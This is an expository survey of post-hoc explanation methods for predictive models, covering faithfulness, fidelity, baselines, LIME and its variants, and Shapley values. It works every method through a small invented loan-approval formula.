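# Post-hoc explanation of predictive models: surrogate models, trained explainers and how far their explanations can be trusted

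## What is explained, and what makes an explanation faithful

A predictive model is a function fitted to past data. It takes the features of a case, such as a patient's symptoms or a borrower's income, and returns a prediction, usually a probability or a class. A post-hoc explainer is a separate procedure that produces a simpler account of what a finished model does, without changing the model.

Some models can be understood without a post-hoc explanation. A reader can follow a short decision tree from top to bottom, or look up the weight of each feature in a small weighted sum. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) contrasts such models with neural networks and with random forests, which pool the outputs of up to thousands of decision trees. Nobody can keep thousands of trees in mind at once, and a linear model with hundreds of active weights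 is not much easier to understand. Readers differ in how much complexity they can handle. The paper cites one report of a user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who worked patiently through 29,050. Sometimes the features themselves are hard to interpret. Many language models, for example, turn each word into a list of numbers that mean nothing to a person.

### A loan model small enough to check

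One invented model will serve as the running example. A lender records three yes/no features of each applicant: sufficient income (I), a clean repayment record (R) and long tenure in the current job (T). Each is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The approval score is

score = 0.1 + 0.2·I + 0.1·R + 0.4·I·R

and the model approves at 0.5 or above.

| Sufficient income (I) | Clean record (R) | Score | Decision |
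|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | approve |

Tenure does not appear in the formula, so it never changes a score. The last term is an interaction that adds 0.4 only when income and record are both good. Good income therefore adds 0.2 to the score of an applicant with a blemished record and 0.6 to the score of one with a clean record, so no single number describes the effect of income for every applicant. Real models contain many such interactions. In the sentence "This is not bad", for example, the positive sentiment comes only from "not" and "bad" together.

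The formula is short enough to understand without an explainer, so we can check any explanation of it against what the formula computes.

### Kinds of explainer, forms of explanation

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, divide the field by whether the work of understanding a model happens during its design or after training. A designer can restrict the model from the start so that people can read it, which makes it inherently interpretable but sometimes less accurate. Or the designer can train whatever model predicts best and analyse it afterwards. This post-hoc analysis leaves the predictions unchanged but may describe the model badly. Some researchers want only readable models in high-stakes decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), however, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify. Their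 example is attention, a component of neural networks. Many people thought its weights directly showed which words mattered, until later studies cast doubt on that reading.

Post-hoc explainers differ in the access they need to the model. A model-agnostic explainer needs only the model's outputs on chosen inputs, so it works on any model. A lender that replaces its model, for example, can keep the same style of explanation. A model-specific explainer uses the model's internals, such as the gradients of a neural network or the branches of a tree.

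Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour on all inputs, and a local one covers a single prediction or its neighbourhood. Many explainers of both kinds fit a surrogate model, a simpler model trained to imitate the original's predictions. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a local method that fits a small linear surrogate around one input. The paper warns that a surrogate's accuracy near one input does not imply accuracy across the whole model, because a feature can matter a lot for one case and little in general.

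Explanations come in four main forms. As an example, a model gives a score of 0.3 to an applicant with sufficient income, a blemished record and long tenure, and refuses the application.

A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. The baseline here is an applicant with satisfactory income, tenure and record, who scores 0.8. Relative to that baseline, this applicant's record contributes −0.5 to the score, and income and tenure contribute 0.

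A rule gives a condition under which the prediction holds, such as "if the record is not clean, the model predicts refusal". The rule holds in the table, where both rows without a clean record end in refusal.

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the input, as close to the original as possible, that receives a different prediction. Here a clean record is the only single change that changes the prediction, and it raises the score to 0.8.

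A text puts the reason into sentences, for example "We declined your application because of your repayment history; your income was sufficient."

All four are correct for this applicant, but none shows that a clean record would not have helped someone with insufficient income. This is a common limitation of local explanations.

### Faithful, convincing, accurate, stable

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg define it by the model's true reasoning process, while Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define it by the model's behaviour for a particular input. An explanation can meet the second definition without meeting the first. For example, a lookup table holding the four loan scores would produce the same outputs as the formula without adding or multiplying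 anything. An explainer with access only to outputs cannot distinguish the table from the formula, so it can at most be faithful to behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the field assumes that two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way.

United States law requires a creditor who refuses a loan to send the applicant the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues read both the regulation's text and the purpose of the underlying law as requiring those reasons to reflect the real basis of the decision.

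Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. A text generator trained on explanations written by people can produce fluent reasons with no guaranteed connection to the model they are supposed to explain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) makes the same point about language models, whose persuasive accounts can leave out the computations that influenced the output. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. An attribution of zero for tenure is faithful to the loan model, but an experienced loan officer might well reject it as absurd.

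Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained image classifiers on pictures of clothing pasted onto unrelated backgrounds, and planted shortcuts in the training data: a coloured square in the corner, a background that matched the label, or a tint over the whole picture. Training objectives that pushed the model's attributions onto the clothing, where a person would want them, raised the plausibility score by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on pictures without the planted correlation by at most 1.6 points. Showing the model the clothing alone during training raised that accuracy by more, up to 4.8 points. Gains in plausibility or accuracy did not reliably come with higher scores on tests of whether the highlighted pixels drove the prediction. The experiment concerns models trained to have plausible explanations, not the explanation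 of a fixed model, but it shows that an explanation can be made to look better while much of the model's reliance on shortcuts remains.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that humans should not judge faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. Nor do better decisions by users prove that explanations are faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the content-word highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights explained how the model worked.

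Fidelity is the measured agreement between a surrogate's predictions and the model's. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, write it as 1 − L(E, B), where L is the average error of the explanation E against the black-box model B over the data. Fidelity is appealing largely because researchers can compute it, but its value depends on which data go into the average. Suppose that the lender's past applicants with long tenure were exactly those with sufficient income and a clean record. The surrogate "approve if tenure is long" then agrees with the loan model on every past case. Its fidelity is 100 percent, even though it names only tenure, which the loan model does not use. The surrogate would wrongly predict approval for an applicant with long tenure and a blemished record.

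Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still mislead, because correlated features can stand in for one another. They also built a bail classifier that used race and gender, and their algorithm searched for high-fidelity rules that replaced both with prior jail terms and missed court dates.

The last property, stability, is how little an explanation changes when the random seed, the input or the retrained model changes slightly. Murdoch and colleagues call it a prerequisite for trust, which seems right when the change is random. If two runs of an explainer on the same applicant name different main reasons, a reader has no reason to believe either. But stability alone proves little, since an explainer that answered "income" for every applicant of every lender would be perfectly stable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026)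 cites a result of this kind from 2018, that if a method's output stays the same after someone randomizes the model's weights, the output explains nothing about the model. A faithful explanation also sometimes has to change abruptly. Two applicants with sufficient income who differ only in their repayment record should get very different numbers for income, 0.2 and 0.6, because the model treats income differently in the two cases.

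Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation simpler than the model drops information, so it will deviate from the model on some inputs, and a critic can always find one. Instead of expecting perfect faithfulness, they would ask how faithful an explanation is, for which models and on which inputs. The degree of faithfulness is hard to measure. Shanklin and colleagues showed that any two of three established measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

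### Treating a feature as absent

A natural way to measure how much a feature matters is to remove it and see how the prediction changes. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found 26 existing methods that use this idea. But most models cannot run with an input missing. The loan formula, for example, has no value until income is set to 0 or 1, so the explainer has to substitute a value for the removed feature. The values substituted for removed features are called the baseline.

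The credit income gets for the approved applicant's score of 0.8 depends on how income is removed. One convention replaces it with a fixed value. Using zero lowers the score to 0.2, so income gets credit for 0.6, although zero here means "insufficient income", not "income unknown". Another convention averages the score over the incomes of all applicants. If half of them have sufficient income, the average of 0.8 and 0.2 is 0.5, so income gets credit for 0.3, and the model would still approve the applicant. A third convention averages only over applicants who share this applicant's known features. If 80 percent of applicants with clean records have sufficient income, the average is 0.68 and income gets credit for 0.12.

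All three answers are arithmetically correct. The baseline can also determine whether an explanation is useful. With a baseline of zeros, the refused applicant's income gets +0.2 and the blemished record gets 0, because the baseline also has a blemished record. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They conclude that no attribution is free of assumptions and ask researchers to report the baseline with the result.

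Filling gaps also creates inputs that no real case resembles. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, discuss methods that shuffle one column of a dataset and leave the rest alone, which can produce retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Such inputs are off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so the model has to extrapolate to score them. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that the resulting measures can mislead badly when features depend strongly on one another. In the loan model, if no past applicant had a clean record without sufficient income, the score of 0.2 for that combination is untested against data, and the 0.6 that income received above depends entirely on that score.

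The model does return 0.2 there, whatever the reason, so one could argue that an explanation of the model should report it. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept that for a single trained model there is no doubt about what caused the drop, but they object that readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data. Suppose a language model is trained to judge the sentiment of single words, and the explainer removes a word by replacing it with a special mask symbol that never occurred in training. Every importance score then depends on the model's output for the mask, which training did not shape and which depends heavily on the designer's settings and the random seed. They propose including inputs with randomly removed features in the training data, which lowered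 accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. This is sensible while a model is still being trained, but it does not help someone who has to explain a finished one.

### Explaining the model or explaining the world

Averaging only over similar cases keeps the inputs realistic, but it divides credit among features according to how they correlate in the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. Averaging over similar cases still gave body mass index credit because it correlates with features the model does use, while averaging that breaks these correlations gave it none.

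Covert and colleagues argue for realistic averaging because they consider it the only kind consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose, and two experiments support them. In the first, they ranked the features of loan applicants by attribution and set the top ones to average values one at a time. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking came from the method that breaks correlations, because the other method led them to change features the model did not use. In the second, they simulated the response of cancer samples to a drug, with 40 of 1,000 genes as the true causes, and realistic averaging recovered more of the 40. Both experiments used linear models, where the effects are easiest to see, but it is fairly clear that an applicant who wants to know what the lender's model did needs an explanation of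 that model, including its quirks.

Such an explanation describes the model and is not evidence about borrowers. Murdoch and colleagues distinguish two sources of error. The model may poorly approximate the relationships in the data, and the explanation may poorly approximate the model. A perfect explanation removes only the second error. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) finds that feature importance carries information about the process behind the data only under certain conditions. The zero for tenure in the loan model means that the lender's formula leaves tenure out, but long-tenured borrowers may still repay more reliably. Likewise, an applicant with sufficient income who cleans up a repayment record will gain 0.5 in score, but whether this makes default less likely is a causal question that can't be settled from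 the formula.

### Learning from a reward

Several explainers in later sections are trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error. The model in training, known as the policy, receives a description of the situation (the state), chooses a move (the action) and gets back a number (the reward). Training makes actions that brought high rewards more likely, and in a task with several steps it aims for the highest total reward. Ordinary supervised training needs a known right answer for each input and a differentiable objective, whose slope shows which way to adjust the model. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) explains that reinforcement learning needs neither, because samples of the reward are enough, even if nobody can write down its formula. In the loan example, the decision jumps from refusal to approval at a score of 0.5 and is flat on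 either side, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction. A policy can still learn to find counterfactuals for it. Suppose the state is the applicant's three features, each action flips one of them, and the reward is 1 for reaching approval minus 0.1 per flip. For the refused applicant with the blemished record, repairing only the record gives a total reward of 0.9, while changing tenure first and then the record gives 0.8. After enough attempts, the policy should learn to repair only the record.

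## Local linear surrogates: LIME and its successors

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes thousands of altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a linear model to the results. This linear model is the local surrogate, and its weights are the explanation. The method has become something of a standard. Stadler, Müller and Harman found in *Green LIME* (2025) that more than 1,000 articles had named it in their title, abstract or keywords by December 2024.

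### The algorithm step by step

LIME first describes the input as a list of parts that a person can understand, each marked as present or absent. In a text the parts are words, and in an image they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. All the parts are present in the original input. The model may work with quite different features, but the explanation uses only these parts.

LIME then turns switches off at random, several thousand times. Each time, Ribeiro and colleagues randomly draw the number of switches to keep on, then choose which ones at random. Each pattern of switches z′ corresponds to an actual input z, such as the text without certain words or the image with certain patches greyed out. The model f returns a score f(z) for each input, and the linear model is fitted to these scores.

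Copies close to the original should count for more, so each copy gets a weight

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where x is the original input and D is a distance (cosine distance for text, Euclidean distance for images). A copy identical to the original has weight 1, and the weight falls towards 0 with distance. The kernel width σ sets how fast it falls. The user chooses σ, and much of the later trouble with LIME comes from this choice.

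The explanation is the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

For each copy, the sum includes the squared gap between the model's score and the surrogate's, multiplied by the copy's weight, so it measures how unfaithful g is near x. The second part, Ω(g), penalises complexity. The framework allows any simple model as g, but the paper uses a weighted sum of the switches. It sets Ω to zero if at most K of the weights in g are nonzero and to infinity otherwise, so K limits the explanation to a length the reader can handle.

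Finding the best K features exactly would require trying too many combinations. LIME approximates the answer with Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the total absolute size of the weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero. LIME gradually weakens the penalty until K features have nonzero weights. It then refits the model on those K features alone, using weighted least squares without the penalty, to get the final weights.

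The time needed to explain a prediction depends on the model, not on the size of the training data. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. First, some behaviour can't be explained by switching parts of the input on or off. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no single patch of the image is responsible. Second, if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, no short weighted sum will describe it. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing that figure to the user.

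### What LIME found in the newsgroup classifier

The paper's best-known example is a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". Its 94 percent accuracy on messages held back from training would normally be enough to trust it, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave the largest weights to words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism group. Removing the headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of frequent posters.

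The held-back messages came from the same newsgroups and had the same headers, so the accuracy test could not reveal the flaw. The example is convincing because a simple count in the training data confirmed what LIME's explanation suggested. An explainer can be somewhat unreliable and still be valuable when its suggestions can be checked this way. An applicant who receives a list of reasons from a lender usually has no way to check them.

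### The loan model under different kernel widths

In this example, an applicant has sufficient income, a clean record and long tenure, and scores 0.8. Turning a switch off sets its feature to 0. The example assumes unlimited samples, to remove the effect of chance, with every on/off pattern equally common. It also assumes no limit on the number of features and no other penalty. A copy of the applicant with k features off gets weight exp(−k/σ²).

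Write q for exp(1/σ²). Under these weights each feature is in effect on with probability p = q/(1+q), independently of the others. The only part of the loan formula that a linear model cannot copy is the interaction 0.4·I·R. Its best linear substitute replaces I·R with p·I + p·R − p². The surrogate's weights are therefore

- income: 0.2 + 0.4p, which equals 0.6 − 0.4/(1+q)
- record: 0.1 + 0.4p, which equals 0.5 − 0.4/(1+q)
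- tenure: 0

| Kernel width σ | Weight of income | Weight of record | Weight of tenure | Surrogate's score for this applicant (true score 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very wide | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.80 |
| very narrow | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 |

LIME gives tenure the correct weight at every width, but the other two weights depend on the width, which has nothing to do with the lender or the applicant. Neither end of the range is wrong. The very wide surrogate is off by 0.1 on all four possible scores. The very narrow one is exact for this applicant and for anyone who differs in one feature, but it predicts −0.3 for someone with neither income nor a clean record, whose true score is 0.1.

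For this applicant, income outweighs the record at every kernel width, but for the refused applicant with sufficient income, a blemished record and long tenure, the order depends on the width. LIME's version for tables treats a switch as on when the altered applicant has the same value as the real one, so turning off "blemished record" means cleaning the record. The weights are then 0.6 − 0.4p for income and −0.1 − 0.4p for the record. A very wide kernel gives +0.4 and −0.3, and a very narrow one +0.2 and −0.5. LIME's software lists features by absolute weight, so income comes first with the wide kernel and the record with the narrow one. With the default width that Stadler and colleagues report for tables, three quarters of the square root of the number of features, the weights are about +0.37 and −0.33. Income then comes first, and a reader who looks only at the first feature would miss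 the record, which is the only feature that counts against the applicant at any width.

### What the weights converge to

*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) does this kind of calculation for linear models with any number of numeric features. LIME's version for tables divides each numeric feature into bins, by default four that each hold a quarter of the training data. A feature's switch is on when the copy's value falls into the same bin as the original's, so the explanation can refer to a range, such as "income between 30,000 and 45,000".

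They found that with enough samples the surrogate's weights settle at fixed values proportional to the model's slopes, and that features the model ignores get zero weight. But the constant of proportionality can differ between features. For the model 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which both features matter equally, the weights came out near 11.4 and −4.1. When they changed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation.

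This first analysis used simplified weights. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, repeated it with the software's default weights and extended it to any bounded model. With a very wide kernel and b bins per feature, the weight of a feature converges to

b/(b − 1) × (average score when the feature stays in its bin − average score overall)

Each feature in the loan model has two values, so b is 2. The average score is 0.35 over all patterns and 0.55 over those with sufficient income, which gives 2 × (0.55 − 0.35) = 0.4 for income, as in the table above. A wide kernel therefore gives a comparison of averages over the whole range of inputs, which is hardly local.

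In the general case, features the model does not use still get coefficients of zero, apart from sampling noise, and small changes to the model still cause only small changes in the explanation. With the default weights, a poor choice of width can no longer reduce the coefficient of a feature used by a linear model to zero, but a poor choice of bins can. In one experiment with ten features and an input near the middle of the data, going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero. This happens because each coefficient compares the average in the input's own bin with the average of the other bins, and the two are about equal for a middle bin.

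Two other results concern faithfulness. All inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, even when the model scores them differently. For a non-linear model of wine data, the weight of one feature changed sign as the kernel width grew, so whether the feature counted for or against the prediction depended on the width. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore recommend wide kernels and consider the default satisfactory.

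Their paper also states that all the weights go to zero as the width does. This is true of LIME's software, which adds a penalty, but it cannot be true of the unpenalised fit they analyse, since the loan model's weights go to 0.6 and 0.5.

### Why two runs disagree

Ribeiro and colleagues described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise because copies far from the original input get low weights. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) showed that for images these low weights are the main cause of the noise.

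By default the software fits the surrogate with a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the fitting error and so pulls the coefficients towards zero. With the wide default kernel for tables and 5,000 samples, the penalty has little effect. For images the default kernel width is 0.25, so a copy of the image that lacks one patch has weight e⁻¹⁶ in the fit, about one ten-millionth, and a copy with 10 of its 20 patches off has weight about 10⁻⁷⁰.

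Random sampling hardly ever produces copies close enough to the original to affect the fit. The chance that a copy keeps at least 19 of 20 patches is about 2 in 100,000, so even 16,384 samples contain on average only a third of one such copy. Almost every error in the sum is therefore multiplied by a number close to zero, while the penalty applies in full. The total is lowest when all the surrogate's weights are close to zero, and the ranking among these tiny weights depends on which copies the random seed produced.

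Tan and colleagues compared the feature lists from different seeds using the Jaccard index, the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. For one image, two seeds gave an index below 0.4, even with 16,384 samples each. Two lists of 20 patches with that index would share at most 11. Over 100 images and ten seeds, the average index was about 0.4 with more than 2,000 samples, and the surrogate explained almost none of the variation in the model's scores.

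Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) had already argued in *OptiLIME* that LIME should not use the ridge penalty. Ridge regression helps when data are noisy, but LIME fits the model's own outputs, which contain no noise. That seems right, but Tan and colleagues found that removing the penalty made LIME only slightly more stable, because when nearly all the sample weights are zero, the data no longer determine a unique solution.

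Their remedy is to draw copies directly from the weighted distribution. Each feature stays on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), which is the q/(1+q) of the loan example, and all copies then get equal weight. With unlimited samples, the result is the same as LIME's. In their theorems, the sample size that guarantees a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of features for LIME, but only as roughly the fifth power of that number for the new sampler. In the experiments, 200 to 400 samples gave stable explanations.

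The stability at the default width is somewhat suspect, though. At σ = 0.25, the formula turns each patch off about once in nine million draws. For an image with 20 patches, the chance that any of 400 copies differs from the original is below one in a thousand. A fit to 400 identical images gives the same result for every seed, but it contains no information about which patch matters. This objection does not apply at wider kernels, where the new sampler still needed fewer samples than LIME.

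### Replacing the sampler

The underlying problem is that on/off switches leave a gap around the input. The nearest copy lacks a whole patch or word, and narrowing the kernel cannot produce a closer one. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) fills the gap with partial changes, such as fading an image patch slightly towards black or shifting a number in a table by a small random amount. The width controls the size of the changes, so no weighting is needed. As the width shrinks, the surrogate's weights approach the model's slopes at the input instead of collapsing to zero. GLIME has a similar version that adds random noise to the input and needs no baseline.

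Partial changes do not suit every model. S-LIME does not work for text because there is no way to delete half a word. A random forest's score is flat between sudden jumps, so small changes produce an explanation of all zeros, which is correct as a slope but useless to the reader. For the loan model, the slopes at the approved applicant are again 0.6 and 0.5, but computing them requires the formula's score for nine tenths of a clean record.

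Stadler and colleagues instead try to reduce the number of queries. Many of LIME's random copies lie so far from the input that they contribute almost nothing to the explanation, yet the model has to score all of them. *Green LIME* replaces random draws with optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics concerned with choosing the measurements that give the most precise estimates for a given number of observations. They report a significant reduction in model evaluations for numeric predictions from tables. The reduction matters most when every prediction is explained, because 5,000 copies require 5,000 extra model runs per case.

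### Choosing the width

OptiLIME automates the choice of the kernel width σ. In a small one-dimensional example, Visani and colleagues observed that a wider kernel makes repeated explanations more alike but worsens the linear fit. In their procedure, the user sets a required quality of fit, such as explaining 90 percent of the variation in the model's scores, and the algorithm searches for the widest kernel that achieves it. They applied it to a model of mortality risk based on 14,407 people. One more year of age added 3.56 points to the risk score of a 65-year-old and 0.79 points to that of a 49-year-old, a difference that a single global weight for age would hide.

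On the wine data, Gaudel and colleagues found that the quality of fit does not always rise or fall steadily as the width changes. In their example, LIME returned all zeros at σ = 0.1, and the ranking of the features changed between σ = 0.75 and σ = 100. Searching for a width also multiplies the computation, since it runs LIME many times for each explanation.

Garreau and von Luxburg favour wide kernels because the weights behave predictably there, while Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) object in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* that the default width for tables is too large to count as local. Both are right about the mathematics, but they disagree about what the explanation is for. A lender who wants to tell an applicant what would have changed the decision needs a narrow kernel, which requires more samples or a better sampler.

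### Replacing the straight line

The loan model's surrogate no longer depends on width if it can include the product of income and the record. It then reproduces the formula exactly, with coefficients of 0.2 for income, 0.1 for the record and 0.4 for their product. The explanation is longer, however, and no longer gives each feature a single number.

HF-LIME, developed by Shrestha and colleagues, changes both LIME's sampler and the form of its surrogate. It draws samples from a ball around the input and fits a surrogate built from piecewise linear functions, whose slopes change at chosen points, adding products of features where they help. Across five datasets, three kinds of model and six kernel widths, the surrogate's average error was 64.8 percent lower than LIME's and 32 percent lower than that of LEMON, a 2023 method that uses the same sampler with an ordinary linear surrogate.

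LEMON alone had cut LIME's error by 47 percent, so most of the improvement came from better samples and a smaller part from the bends in HF-LIME's surrogate. HF-LIME did not always beat LEMON. For a neural network on breast cancer data at the default width, HF-LIME's error was 0.287 and LEMON's was 0.228. The error is also measured on the full surrogate, but the user sees only one number per feature, which HF-LIME gets by adding up the pieces that involve that feature. This summary can be much less faithful than the full surrogate.

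Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use a tree as the surrogate. They fit an ordinary decision tree to the altered copies, make its sharp splits gradual and then adjust all the splits together to match the model more closely. They report that the resulting tree has consistently higher fidelity than standard LIME surrogates on several tabular datasets but needs more computation. Other successors, such as Anchors and LORE, use rules instead of weights. KernelSHAP keeps LIME's linear fit but changes the weighting and drops the penalty.

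### Cheaper queries for language models

Even with these changes, LIME is expensive to use on a large language model behind a paid interface. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, give the example of someone who wants to shorten a prompt by removing the examples that matter least. Using 1,000 altered copies for each of 50 test questions takes 50,000 queries. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, these would cost over $100, which could easily be more than the shorter prompt saves.

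The method sends the altered copies to a small, cheap language model and uses the resulting explanation for the expensive one. This only makes sense if the two models behave alike, so the method tests for that in two stages. Once per task, a statistical test on up to 50 inputs checks whether explanations from the cheap model reach, on average, at least 90 percent of the fidelity of those obtained by querying the expensive model directly. Then, for each new input, the method checks whether both models give the same prediction. If they don't, it queries the expensive model for the explanation instead.

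Across twelve models released in 2024, the first test was correct 98.9 percent of the time when it accepted a cheap model. For LIME, it also rejected roughly a fifth of the cheap models that would have been good enough. The cost of explaining GPT-4o fell by 90.5 percent on average, though savings varied by task. On multiple-choice exam questions, LIME's cost fell by at most a factor of about five when the cheap model also ran through a paid interface.

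The reported fidelity of over 90 percent is relative to the fidelity of direct explanations. On the exam questions, a surrogate based on a small Qwen model correctly predicted 80.8 percent of GPT-4o's answers to altered inputs, and one based on GPT-4o itself predicted 88.0 percent. On film-review sentences the gap was much smaller, with 89.6 percent for the Qwen-based surrogate and 91.7 percent for the GPT-4o-based one.

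This is accurate enough for improving prompts. Liu and colleagues planted misleading examples in GPT-4o's prompts, then removed those that the explanations marked as harmful. Accuracy on the film reviews recovered to 94.0 percent with cheap explanations and 94.2 percent with direct ones, compared with 87.1 percent when they removed examples at random.

A LIME explanation would be much harder to defend as a reason given to a refused applicant. The task-wide test guarantees fidelity only on average, and the check on the individual case compares predictions without comparing the reasons behind them. The tenure-only rule from the discussion of fidelity would pass that check for the applicant with all three features, and LIME would then output tenure as the reason for the approval.

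## Shapley values as a fitted surrogate

LIME's weights for the approved applicant depended on a kernel width that somebody had to choose. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) instead lists properties that any set of feature weights ought to have and shows that only one set has them all. These weights are Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Lundberg and Lee named their version SHAP. Like LIME, it can be computed by fitting a linear surrogate to altered copies of the input.

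### Averaging over all orders

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the score over all possible orders of adding the features one at a time, starting with none present. Its contribution in each order is the change in the score when it is added, which can depend on which features were added earlier.

For the loan applicant with sufficient income, a clean record and long tenure, the score starts at 0.1 when all three features are absent and count as 0. If income is added before the record, income raises the score by 0.2 and the record raises it by 0.5. If the record is added first, it raises the score by 0.1 and income raises it by 0.6. Tenure adds nothing in any order. Income comes before the record in three of the six orders, so income's Shapley value is (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4, the record's is (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3 and tenure's is 0. The three values add up to 0.7, which is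 the applicant's score of 0.8 minus the starting score of 0.1. In effect, the interaction of 0.4 is split equally between income and the record.

For n features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are present. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

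*The Explanation Game* (2019) summarises four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies together. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the total being divided, here 0.7. Symmetry requires two features that always contribute the same amount to get the same value. The dummy axiom requires a feature that never contributes, such as tenure, to get zero. Linearity requires each feature's value for a sum of two models to equal the sum of its values for the separate models.

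Lundberg and Lee rely on a related property called consistency, which some older methods lack. If a model changes so that a feature contributes more, the feature's value must not fall. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, compare two small decision trees for disease risk. In the first, the risk is 80 for a patient with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. In the second, a cough also adds 10. One older method follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each change in the average risk to the feature just checked. The second tree checks cough first, because cough now matters more, and the older method's credit for cough drops from 40 to 25. The Shapley value for cough rises from 30 to 35. They also showed the first tree to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the patient's extra risk between the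 two symptoms. The most popular answer was the equal split that Shapley values give, which is evidence that the explanation is plausible to people but not that it is faithful to the model.

### The same numbers from a regression

KernelSHAP, the model-agnostic method in the 2017 paper, gets these values without going through the orders. It uses LIME's on/off switches and LIME's squared error, but gives a copy with k of its n features on the weight

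(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k features. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on the empty copy and on the full one. For the loan applicant this fixes the intercept at 0.1 and forces the three feature weights to add up to 0.7. The six remaining copies all have weight 1/3.

Let a be the weight of income. The copy in which only income is on has a score of 0.3, which is 0.2 above the intercept, so its squared error is (a − 0.2)². The copy in which only income is off has a score of 0.2, and the other two weights add up to 0.7 − a, so its squared error is (a − 0.6)². The sum of these errors is smallest at a = 0.4. The same calculation gives 0.3 for the record and 0 for tenure. The three weights add up to 0.7 as required, so they are the solution.

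KernelSHAP drops LIME's penalty and also weights the copies differently. LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the original input, whereas KernelSHAP's are equally large for copies with one feature on and copies with one feature off, and smallest for copies with half their features on. With 20 features, a copy with one feature on or one feature off has a weight of 0.05, and a copy with ten features on has a weight of about 0.000001. The surrogate therefore describes the model's behaviour over the whole range from the baseline to the applicant, rather than in the applicant's neighbourhood.

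For the approved applicant, LIME with a very wide kernel happened to give the same weights as the Shapley values, 0.40 and 0.30. The two differ once three features interact. If the score contained a term 0.6·I·R·T, the Shapley values would give each feature 0.2 for it, and wide-kernel LIME would give each only 0.15. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016), an experiment with a decision tree on ten features found that some effects reversed direction between the two sets of weights.

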